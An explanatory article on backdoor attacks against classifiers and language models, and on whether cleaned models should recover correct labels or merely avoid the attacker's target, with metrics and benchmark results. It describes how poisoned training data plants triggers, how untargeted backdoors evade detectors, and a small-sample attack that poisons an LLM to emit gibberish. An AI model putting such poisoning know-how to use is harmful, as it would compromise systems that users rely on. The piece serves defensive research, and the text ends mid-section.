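# What a model cleaned of a backdoor should do when the trigger appears: give the correct answer, or only avoid the attacker's target

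## Backdoors, model cleaning and the two goals a defender can set

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it returns an answer the attacker chose in advance. Most research concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier might identify the type of road sign in a photograph, or label a program file as harmless or malicious. Attackers have also put backdoors into models for text, audio, graphs and game-playing, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*.

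Another line of research tries to remove the backdoor by altering a suspect model until the trigger stops working. A defender can take this to mean only that the model no longer gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, or, more strictly, that it gives the correct answer.

### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 photographs of American road signs and a neural network that finds the sign in a photograph and classifies it as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. A version trained without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0%.

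Gu and his co-authors planted the backdoor by copying some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changing the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. The network learns what signs look like from the ordinary photographs, and in the copies only the yellow square explains the wrong label. In a network trained with the same square, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the square was in the picture.

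The backdoored network scored 89.3% on clean photographs, less than a percentage point below a network without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. That rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

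A backdoor lets the attacker cause an error on demand that nobody else is likely to trigger by accident. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train the network and accepts the result if it does well enough on photographs the customer held back. None of those photographs has a sticker on it, so the network passes.

The attacker does not have to run the training either. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can only add material to the training data from suppliers who control the whole process. Controlling only the labels can be enough. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced an attack that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but none of the images. The resulting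 model classified 99.7% of truck pictures containing the trigger as deer.

The answer the attacker wants is the target label. It may be a single class for every input, or it may depend on the input, as when Gu's team trained a digit reader to report each triggered digit as the next one up. (Some attackers set no target label and want any wrong answer.)

### What the defender has to work with

In most of this literature, the defender is whoever receives the finished model. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences into four kinds: testing whether a model has a backdoor, filtering the training data, training in a way that resists poisoned data, and repairing a model after training. According to the paper, repair has become the mainstream approach because it doesn't require control over training, which the attacker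 may well have had.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a defence for malware classifiers, states the usual assumptions. The defender has the model's weights and a small clean dataset that represents all the classes, but knows nothing about the trigger or how the attacker inserted it, and cannot get the full training set to retrain the model from scratch. The size of the clean dataset varies between papers. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows 5% of the training data, and *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) allows between 1% and 10%.

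A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make triggered inputs, and so cannot check whether the cleaning worked, whichever goal they set. They can only measure accuracy on clean inputs. Researchers can check because they planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger.

Cleaning methods approach their goal indirectly. Triggered images drive certain neurons far above their normal range, so UNIT estimates the normal range of every neuron from clean images, caps anything higher, and keeps tightening the caps as long as clean accuracy drops by no more than a set amount, 2% by default. Karim's method retrains only the last layer of the network on clean images, using an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss surface. Neither method processes triggered images. If either one breaks the link between trigger and target label, the label that a triggered image gets instead is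 a by-product.

Some papers consider defenders with different access than usual. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, also cover the case where the defender has the poisoned training set but no clean dataset. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), on language models, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

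### Three numbers

Write $f$ for a model, $x$ for a clean input, $y$ for its correct label, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target label. Let $D$ be a clean test set and $D_{nt}$ the part of it whose correct label is not $t$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy (C-Acc) is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right:

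$$\text{C-Acc} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D_{nt}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{nt}}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=t]$$

Robust accuracy (R-Acc) is the share of the same triggered inputs that receive their original label:

$$\text{R-Acc} = \frac{1}{|D_{nt}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{nt}}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=y]$$

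*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses these names. Other papers give R-Acc various names or leave it out.

Without the restriction to $D_{nt}$, a flawless model that never had a backdoor would score an ASR of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, because a tenth of the triggered pictures belong to the target class. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, include this restriction in their formula, but the verbal definitions in Gao and colleagues and in PBP do not mention it.

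ASR and R-Acc add up to at most 1, as Wu and colleagues note, because no input can receive both the target label and its original label. The remainder is the share of triggered inputs that got some other wrong label. Suppose an attacker wants stop signs with a sticker on them to be read as speed limits, and a cleaned network labels 100 such signs as 2 speed limits, 50 stop signs and 48 warnings. Its ASR of 2% makes the backdoor look removed, but its R-Acc is only 50%.

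A low ASR also calls for caution because it is an average over the test inputs the evaluator used. Riaz and Yu further trained backdoored models on triggered inputs with the correct labels, as a defender who knew the trigger would, and stopped once ASR had fallen into a chosen low range. A search that adjusts a triggered input step by step still reached the target label in far fewer steps in these models than in clean ones. An attacker who kept a copy of the model could run that search in private and submit only an input that works.

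### The two goals, written down

Let $f_c$ be the cleaned model. Everyone wants $f_c(x)=y$ on clean inputs. The goals differ in the second condition, for inputs whose original label is not already the target:

$$\text{target avoidance:}\quad f_c(T(x))\neq t$$

$$\text{label recovery:}\quad f_c(T(x))=y$$

Any model that satisfies the second condition satisfies the first. The reverse does not hold in general.

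Published threat models differ on which goal they set. Cheng and colleagues state the aim of UNIT as removing the backdoor effect so that inputs with the trigger "cannot cause the target prediction", and their formal objective is exactly the target-avoidance condition. Karim and colleagues require the purified model to output the true label on triggered inputs, as does *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024). Mu and colleagues set the same goal, with an equation in which the model outputs $y$ with and without the trigger. A paper's name for the task doesn't show which goal it sets. Cheng's team calls it mitigation, Karim's purification and Mu's erasing, and a reader could easily take these for synonyms.

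Researchers do not always measure the goal they set. UNIT reports clean accuracy and ASR, which match its goal. Across fourteen attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR falls from 98.39% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy falls from 94.26% to 91.77%. Karim's team set the stricter goal of recovering the correct label, but their comparison of fine-tuning methods reports the same two metrics. Against BadNets, their method lowers ASR from 100% to 1.86% and clean accuracy from 92.96% to 88.32%. These figures are compatible with an R-Acc as high as 98% or as low as zero, so they are evidence that the model avoids the attacker's target, but not that it recovers the correct label.

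Mu and colleagues' explanation of their method has a similar gap. They fine-tune the backdoored model on correctly labeled adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations computed to make the model err. They found that in a backdoored model, these images activate much the same neurons as triggered images do. Fine-tuning on them therefore ties the trigger's features to many classes instead of one, which breaks the link to the target label. This is a good reason to expect the model to stop outputting the target. Concluding that it will output the original label also requires assuming that the rest of the image is enough to determine the answer once the trigger has lost its effect. That may often be true, but it needs to be measured separately.

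### Two classes, three classes, two hundred

With only two classes, a model that avoids the attacker's target also gives the correct answer whenever the original label is not the target, because only one other class remains.

In malware detection, avoiding the attacker's target also gives the correct answer. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as benign, and the only other label, "malicious", is correct. Nguyen and colleagues aim for a model that performs correctly even on triggered inputs, but their formal definition of purification only requires a high loss on the target label. The difference doesn't matter in their setting. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label, so once the loss for "benign" exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the probability of "benign" is below one half and the model classifies the file as malicious. R-Acc is likewise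 100% minus ASR. In one of their tests on Android apps, ASR fell from 99.72% to 0.89%, so about 99% of the triggered malware was classified correctly.

The same definition is much weaker with more classes. A target label with probability below one half can still be the most probable of $K$ labels. Only a loss above $\ln K$ on the target label guarantees that another label is more probable, and that label may not be the correct one.

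Under target avoidance, a cleaned model may output any of $K-2$ wrong labels without violating the goal, so the room for error grows with the number of classes $K$. As an extreme example, suppose cleaning damages a model so badly that it guesses at random among all classes on triggered inputs. Its ASR and R-Acc are then both $1/K$.

| Task | Classes | Wrong labels allowed under target avoidance | ASR and R-Acc of a random guesser |
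|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| U.S. road signs in *BadNets* | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 10% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 43 | 41 | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 198 | 0.5% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a model that guesses at random when the trigger appears would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5%, which is lower than UNIT's average on CIFAR-10. Judged by ASR alone, it would look excellent, even though it would be useless whenever the trigger appeared. With two classes, the problem would be easy to see because random guessing would give an ASR of 50%, which is obviously bad.

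### Original according to whom

Label recovery also leaves open what the "original" answer is. The literature contains three definitions, which can give different answers for the same input.

The most common standard for a cleaned model's answer is the true label $y$, which Karim's and Mu's teams use. It is easy to score when the test set has labels. It can be too demanding, because even a model that never had a backdoor makes mistakes, and the trigger may cause some of them. Gu and colleagues tested their honestly trained road-sign network on photographs with the yellow square added, and its average accuracy was 82.0%, against 90.0% without the square. Perfect removal of that backdoor should therefore give an R-Acc of around 82%. An evaluator who required 90% would be blaming the defender for errors that the square causes even in a network without a backdoor.

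That suggests the second candidate, the answer a never-poisoned model $f_0$ gives to the same triggered input. The goal then becomes $f_c(T(x)) = f_0(T(x))$. This comparison is already implicit in the 2017 paper, where an attack succeeds if the backdoored model's output on a triggered input differs from the honestly trained model's.

The honest model, trained entirely on clean labels, is also a baseline for target avoidance. Dey and Islam trained such models and measured how often they confused triggered images with the attacker's target class. They classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 5% after cleaning therefore means that no detectable dog-to-cat backdoor remains, but for truck-to-deer it is fifty times the natural rate. Even an honest model would fail a literal requirement never to output the target label on a triggered input.

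The defender doesn't have $f_0$. Researchers can train such a model for comparison, but a defender who already had a clean model wouldn't need to clean a backdoored one.

The third candidate is the answer of the backdoored model itself when the trigger is absent. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* defines success this way. Its authors want the cleaned model's distribution over replies to a triggered prompt to be approximately the backdoored model's distribution over replies to the same prompt without the trigger:

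$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model the defender received, $\theta'$ for the weights after cleaning, and $\tau$ for the rule that inserts the trigger. This reference is a sensible choice for a language model. An open-ended question rarely has one correct reply, so the true label can't serve as the reference, and the defender in that paper has no access to the model from before the attacker inserted the backdoor. The reference is trustworthy because a backdoored model has to behave normally on ordinary inputs or its owner will notice.

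Using the model's own trigger-free answer as the reference carries over its ordinary mistakes. The fourteen backdoored models in the UNIT experiments were right on 94.26% of clean images on average, so this answer would differ from the true label on roughly one image in seventeen. The difference hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues report that PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network, reaches only 57.81% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with normal training and no attack. A cleaned version that ignored the trigger completely, and so met the third standard, would have an R-Acc of about 58%. R-Acc can therefore only be interpreted alongside the same model's clean accuracy.

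## Why a wrong answer the attacker did not choose can still be a security failure

Suppose a defender cleans the road-sign network, and it stops labelling stop signs that have a yellow square on them as speed limits. It now labels most of them as warning signs. That fully meets the goal of avoiding the attacker's target, but a car relying on the network would still drive into the intersection.

The case for calling this a security failure has four steps:

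1. Only the attacker knows the trigger, and so decides which inputs carry it, and when.
2. The cleaned network is right about most ordinary signs and wrong about most signs with the trigger, so the trigger is causing the errors.
3. The attacker can still make the network fail at a chosen place and time. Cleaning has taken away only the choice of error.
4. If any error does the damage, losing that choice costs the attacker nothing.

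The fourth step depends on what the system is for, but the other three apply to any cleaned model that stays wrong on triggered inputs. In 2017, Gu and colleagues used the term "untargeted attack" for one that aims only to lower accuracy on triggered inputs and therefore succeeds whenever the answer is wrong. By that definition, a cleaned model with an ASR of 0% and an R-Acc of 0% still contains a working backdoor, which the defender has changed from targeted to untargeted.

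### Which wrong answers do harm

The set $H(y)$ contains the wrong labels that help the attacker when the correct label is $y$. If $H(y)$ contains only the target label $t$, avoiding $t$ is enough. If it contains every label except $y$, the model has to output $y$ or, where the system allows it, decline to answer.

| System | Triggered input | Wrong answers that help the attacker | Target avoidance enough? |
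|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign reader | Stop sign | Speed limit, warning | No |
| Malware filter | Malicious file | Benign | Yes |
| Face lock that names the person | Intruder's face | Any enrolled name | No |
| Face lock that answers yes or no | Intruder's face | Yes | Yes |
| Watchlist camera | Face of a listed person | Any unlisted name, or no match | No |

Gu's team also built an untargeted attack on road signs. In training, they gave signs of all three kinds a random wrong label whenever the yellow square was present. The resulting network classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the network trained on clean data. It still scored 86.4% on clean signs.

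They then retrained a backdoored network for American signs to read Swedish ones, as a customer who had downloaded it might. The retraining replaced the layers that produce the labels, so the network could no longer output an American target label, but the square still reduced its accuracy. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the square. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on signs with the square.

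The malware filter is the opposite case, even when it has more than two classes. Nguyen and colleagues also consider filters that sort malware into families, and their Android collection has 400 families. A file assigned to the wrong family may mislead an analyst, but the filter still blocks it. ASR therefore measures the danger directly. On Windows program files, their method cut ASR from 99.23% to 17.83%, so about one triggered malicious file in six still got through.

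ASR and R-Acc both leave out inputs whose correct label is already the target, so neither covers harmless files here. A cleaned filter that flagged every triggered file as malicious would have an ASR of 0% and an R-Acc of 100%, yet an attacker could use the trigger to get legitimate software blocked. Gu and colleagues mention an older attack of this kind, in which Chung and Mok got the intrusion-detection system Autograph to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.

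In face recognition, whether a wrong answer is a security failure depends on what the system controls. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing such systems, separates impersonation, where the attacker wants to pass for one particular person, from dodging, where any wrong identity will do. A lock that identifies people falls between the two, because the attacker can pass for anyone allowed in. If the lock used to mistake an intruder for Alice and, after cleaning, mistakes the same intruder for Bob, who also works in the building, the door still opens. The usual measure for face systems, the false match rate, covers both errors. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) defines it as the probability that a system accepts images of two different people as a match, whoever they are.

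*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor in a lock that compares the face at the camera with the one on file for the PIN the user enters. The backdoor makes the attacker's face match every face on file, so the attacker can pose as anyone enrolled. The lock can only output "yes" or "no", and the attacker's target is always "yes". If the cleaned lock outputs "no" to the attacker's face, it has both avoided the target and given the correct answer.

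A watchlist reverses the incentives, because a person on it gains from any answer that isn't a name on the list. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) cites news reports of a company that allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm represented clients in a case against it.

### Backdoors with no target label

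Some attackers want arbitrary errors. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) presents an untargeted backdoor for image classifiers. It describes all earlier backdoors as targeted, which overlooks Gu's randomly mislabelled signs. The attacker wants to stay unnoticed, get triggered images misclassified, and spread the errors over many classes, because many defences look for errors concentrated in a single class. In the full-range version any wrong class will do, while in the narrow-range version the errors fall within a small set of classes that the attacker picks.

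For the full-range version, Wu and Zhang count any wrong answer as a success, so their success rate is 100% minus R-Acc and not the ASR defined earlier. These are its results, with CIFAR-100 being a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes:

| Dataset | Triggered images misclassified | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of a model with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.79% | 93.49% | 93.91% |
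| GTSRB | 99.94% | 98.36% | 98.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.84% | 74.60% | 74.98% |

An evaluator who looked for a target label in these models could easily miss the backdoor. Wu and Zhang report how evenly the errors spread as a score of $1-s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shares that the classes receive. With $K$ classes, the largest share any one class can have is

$$\frac{1}{K} + s\sqrt{K-1}$$

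On GTSRB the score was 0.985, which means that at most about 12% of the errors could fall in one class. ASR measured against the most common wrong label would therefore be at most about 12%, even if the model misclassified nearly every triggered image. The score is less informative on CIFAR-100, where 0.971 looks close to an even spread but would still allow 30% of the errors to fall in one class.

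Wu and Zhang tried three well-known detection methods, and all three failed. STRIP provides the clearest evidence that they failed because the attack has no target label. It overlays random patterns on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger forces one label. Predictions for Wu and Zhang's triggered images varied at least as much as those for clean images. The other two failures have a second explanation. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, and Wu and Zhang attribute its failure to their trigger being large and complex. SentiNet cuts out a suspicious region and pastes it onto other images to see whether they all get the same label, but this trigger covers the whole picture, so there is no separate region to cut out.

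Wu and Zhang also tried to remove the backdoor. After ten epochs of neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the model on clean images with a second model as its teacher, the attack's success rate was still 66.89%, and clean accuracy had fallen to 77.34%. The pruning results are hard to interpret. At the heaviest pruning, they report a success rate of 17.48% and a clean accuracy of 25.28%. A model that gets three quarters of ordinary images wrong is very unlikely to get more than 80% of triggered ones right, so "success" must mean something narrower here than any wrong answer. They also don't specify which version of the attack they tested pruning against.

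### A different target for every class

An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target, usually the next class in the list. The attacker controls every answer, but the errors are spread across classes. Whether to call this targeted is partly a matter of convention. *BadBone* (2026), an attack on the pretrained image models used in visual prompt learning, treats next-class relabelling as a form of untargeted attack, while *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts it as targeted.

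Hou and colleagues measured how both kinds affect the detection of poisoned images in a training set before anyone trains on it, which is a different task from cleaning a finished model. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a range of triggers, each in an all-to-one version (one target for everything), an all-to-all version and an untargeted version, and ran five existing detection methods.

With the BadNets trigger, the five methods found 99.06% to 100% of the poisoned images when the attack had a single target, but only 0.04% to 20.38% in the all-to-all version and 0.06% to 9.42% in the untargeted version. Across all the triggers, no method found more than about 35% in any all-to-all attack or 17% in any untargeted one. Some did worse than picking images at random. For example, one flagged 9.42% of the poisoned images in the untargeted BadNets attack and 10.46% of the clean ones.

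Hou and colleagues' explanation is that these methods assume the link from trigger to target is easier to learn than ordinary image features, which is usually true when there is a single target. When they trained networks on the poisoned data, the ASR of all-to-one backdoors came close to 100% within the first few epochs, while the ASR of the others rose more slowly than accuracy on clean images. Their method, FLARE, doesn't rely on that assumption. It collects abnormal activations from all the hidden layers and looks for a tight cluster. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 95.76% of the poisoned images in every all-to-all attack and at least 80.52% in every untargeted attack.

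Removing an all-to-all backdoor from a trained model seems to be easier than detecting the poisoned data. Hou's team tested six removal methods on seven all-to-all attacks, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of between 56% and 94% before cleaning. Five of the methods brought it below 13% on every attack, and the sixth did so on all but one. But ASR counts only the one wrong label the attack assigns to each class, so on CIFAR-10 it ignores the eight other wrong labels an image could get. The comparison also leaves out untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

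### Gibberish as the goal

An attacker can aim for plain failure even in a language model, which writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

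They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says an attacker could put the trigger on particular websites to make backdoored models unusable when they retrieve pages from them. The attack works whatever nonsense the models produce. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and says it's unclear whether the same small number of documents would work for more harmful behaviour. It also notes that earlier work found other goals, such as getting a model past its safety guardrails, harder to achieve. So an attacker who doesn't care about the exact output may also have an easier job.

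Avoiding the attacker's target is a poor goal for cleaning a model backdoored to output gibberish. The cleaned model could meet that goal by responding to the trigger with fluent text on the wrong subject, which would have low perplexity and be just as useless to the person asking. Souly and colleagues also trained a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. A cleaned model that switched to French would no longer give the attacker's output but would still fail its user whenever the trigger appeared.

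### Three replies

One reply is that a backdoor loses most of its value to an attacker who can't choose the answer. Wu and Zhang, who designed an untargeted attack, largely agree. They call a purely untargeted backdoor self-weakening, and they built theirs to give the attacker some control over the range of errors. The reply is correct for the malware filter and the yes-or-no lock, but not for the stop sign, the watchlist or the gibberish backdoor, where the attacker never needed a particular wrong answer.

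The attacker's loss of control may also be incomplete. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that models with a very low ASR after cleaning can still contain traces of the backdoor, and that an attacker can reactivate it just by querying the model. The wrong answers may be predictable, too. When Wu and Zhang tested an earlier untargeted attack, 890 of 1,000 triggered images from one class ended up in the same wrong class. Their explanation is that a model trained only to avoid the correct class settles on the nearest alternative. Training a model to avoid the attacker's target could plausibly have the same effect, and an attacker with access to the cleaned model could then find out which label to expect. That is a conjecture, but evaluators could check it by counting which wrong labels triggered inputs receive. (Formal definitions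 of mitigation try to say when a wrong output is free of the attacker's influence.)

Another reply is that some errors on triggered inputs have nothing to do with the backdoor. This is true, since Gu's honest network also did worse on signs with the yellow square, and the size of the effect varies greatly between triggers. Hou and colleagues tested their triggers on a CIFAR-10 model that had never been poisoned. Using their measure for untargeted attacks, they found that the BadNets patch caused errors on 0.50% of images, while the Blend trigger, which mixes a pattern into the whole picture, caused errors on 69.55%. (The measure apparently leaves out images the model gets wrong without a trigger, since the model misclassifies 5.84% of clean ones.) In models with the untargeted backdoor, the rates were 92.50% for the patch and 80.82% for Blend, increases of 92 and 11 percentage points.

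A defender may have removed the Blend backdoor perfectly even if the model still misclassifies two thirds of triggered images. The system remains easy to fool, but removing the backdoor would not fix that. The same excuse doesn't work for errors on the patch, or on Gu's road signs, where a network without the backdoor still reads most of the stickered signs correctly.

The third reply is that the trigger may hide the evidence the model needs. If a sticker covered the whole sign, no model could identify the sign, and it would be unreasonable to demand the original label. Gu's yellow square hides very little of the sign. The Blend trigger is less clear. A never-poisoned model could fail on it because the pattern destroys the information or because the model was not trained on anything like it. Researchers could find out which by training a model on triggered images with their correct labels.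 If it does well on new triggered images, the evidence is still there.

This reply doesn't apply to some systems. Souly and colleagues append their trigger phrase to the end of a prompt, so the model still has the whole original request to answer. A malicious file also has to keep its harmful code to be useful to the attacker.

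## BackdoorBench: the same defences scored both ways

BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, runs many defences against the same attacks and records both ASR and R-Acc, so its results can show whether the choice of goal changes which defence looks best. The 2024 edition contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, including shared adversarial unlearning, which trains a model away from the attacker's target. The team tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16) and five poisoning ratios (the share of the training set that the attacker alters) between 0.1% and 10%.

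Testing every combination of these would take 15,360 experiments, and the team reports 11,492. Some combinations are impossible. For example, an attacker who alters only pictures of the target class has too few of them to reach high poisoning ratios.

Wu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against ASR for PreAct-ResNet18 at 5% poisoning and conclude that most defences weaken the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy much. They then plot R-Acc against ASR to see whether the cleaned models also classify the triggered pictures correctly.

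### Reading the gap

ASR and R-Acc can be read together through the gap they leave below 1:

$$G = 1 - \text{ASR} - \text{R-Acc}$$

The gap between 100% and the sum of ASR and R-Acc is the share of triggered inputs given some other wrong label. Ideally, cleaning raises R-Acc by as much as it lowers ASR, so Wu and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of good recovery.

That only works once ASR is low, because an intact backdoor also has a gap near zero. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the complete CIFAR-10 results for the benchmark's 2022 edition. They include a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. With 5% poisoning, fine-tuning the model on clean pictures did almost nothing, leaving ASR at 96.34%, R-Acc at 2.81% and the gap at 0.85%. With 10% poisoning,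 the same fine-tuning worked far better, cutting ASR to 11.34% and raising R-Acc to 59.58%, even though the gap was larger, at 29.08%.

(It may seem odd that more poison made the backdoor easier to remove. The 2024 edition's explanation is that the heavily poisoned model had fitted the clean pictures less closely, with 92% accuracy on the fine-tuning set instead of 99%, so fine-tuning changed its weights more.)

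### More classes, wider gap

Across the attack-defence pairs in the 2024 plot, the gap is smallest on CIFAR-10, then grows on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes rises in the same order, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the right label is harder to recover when there are more labels to choose from. But the datasets also differ in how well a normally trained model does on them. These are the figures for PreAct-ResNet18:

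| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy, normal training | Ordinary errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% | 6.35% | Smallest |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.11% | 1.89% | Second smallest |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% | 29.03% | Second largest |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.81% | 42.19% | Largest |

A cleaned model that ignored the trigger completely would still make its ordinary errors, and nearly all of them would count towards the gap. Even after perfect cleaning, the gap would be about 42% on Tiny ImageNet and 29% on CIFAR-100. Much of the widening therefore comes from ordinary errors.

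Only GTSRB separates the two explanations. Its gap is wider than CIFAR-10's, but it would be the smallest of all if ordinary errors explained everything. This supports the class-count explanation, though it's a single comparison between datasets that also differ in other ways. For example, several GTSRB classes are speed limit signs that differ only in the number, so a small disturbance might make a model confuse them. A better test would vary the number of classes within one dataset, such as by training on 10, 50 and all 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

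The gap can also be wide when there are few classes. The 2022 supplement includes tests on BERT, a language model, trained to sort the news stories in the AG's News dataset into four topics. The ONION defence deletes suspicious words from a story before the model reads it. Against an attack that hides its trigger in word substitutions, ONION reduced ASR from 99.19% to 68.03% but raised R-Acc only from 0.61% to 10.97%. About two thirds of the stories that stopped getting the target label got another wrong label.

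### Low attack success, poor recovery

Recovery varies widely on CIFAR-10, even though the number of classes is always ten. The supplement lists results for nine defences against eight attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 at 10% poisoning. In 29 of the 72 pairs, ASR ended below 5%, so all 29 are successes or close to it by the target-avoidance goal. R-Acc in these 29 pairs ranges from 13.32% to 91.12%, with 18 at roughly 80% or more and the other 11 below 70%.

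Three attacks show how far apart two defences can be:

| Attack | Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | None | 84.59% | 99.92% | 0.07% |
| | Fine-Pruning | 89.53% | 0.44% | 13.32% |
| | Neural Cleanse | 90.43% | 6.99% | 62.00% |
| Input-aware | None | 90.67% | 98.26% | 1.66% |
| | Fine-Pruning | 91.74% | 0.04% | 44.54% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 93.12% | 1.72% | 90.53% |
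| WaNet | None | 91.25% | 89.73% | 9.76% |
| | Fine-Pruning | 91.46% | 1.09% | 69.73% |
| | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 85.73% | 0.43% | 86.50% |

The input-aware attack uses a generator to make a different trigger for every picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes what is left. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights.

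Against the input-aware attack, Fine-Pruning reduces ASR to 0.04% but misclassifies more than half of the triggered pictures, while plain fine-tuning misclassifies fewer than one in ten. Someone who saw only C-Acc and ASR, and cared most about ASR, would choose Fine-Pruning over plain fine-tuning.

Fine-Pruning does worse still on MobileNetV3-Large, a smaller network. Against four of the eight attacks, it reduced ASR to between 0.00% and 1.46% and kept clean accuracy between 80.79% and 83.13%, but R-Acc was only 11.80% to 19.52%. Guessing at random among the nine non-target classes would give 11.1%. In these four cases, the trigger still makes the model answer wrongly more than 80% of the time, so Fine-Pruning has in effect turned a targeted backdoor into an untargeted one.

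The tables don't list which wrong labels these pictures received, so they can't show whether most got the same one. BackdoorBench has a tool that could show this by printing a confusion matrix, a table of how often each class gets each label.

### Two summary scores

Comparing three numbers per defence is awkward, so the 2024 edition defines two scores that combine them. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers and is about the target-avoidance goal. Writing "before" for the backdoored model and "after" for the cleaned one,

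$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}) - \max(0,\ \text{C-Acc}_{\text{before}} - \text{C-Acc}_{\text{after}}) + 1}{2}$$

The robust improvement rate (RIR) is new in the benchmark and replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in R-Acc, which makes it a score for label recovery:

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{R-Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{R-Acc}_{\text{before}}) - \max(0,\ \text{C-Acc}_{\text{before}} - \text{C-Acc}_{\text{after}}) + 1}{2}$$

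Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Both subtract any loss of clean accuracy, but neither rises when clean accuracy improves.

Suppose a backdoored model has a C-Acc of 93%, an ASR of 97% and an R-Acc of 3%. Defences A and B both bring C-Acc to 92% and ASR to 2%, but R-Acc is 91% after A and 11% after B. DER is the same for both:

$$\text{DER}_A = \text{DER}_B = \frac{0.95 - 0.01 + 1}{2} = 0.97$$

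RIR separates them:

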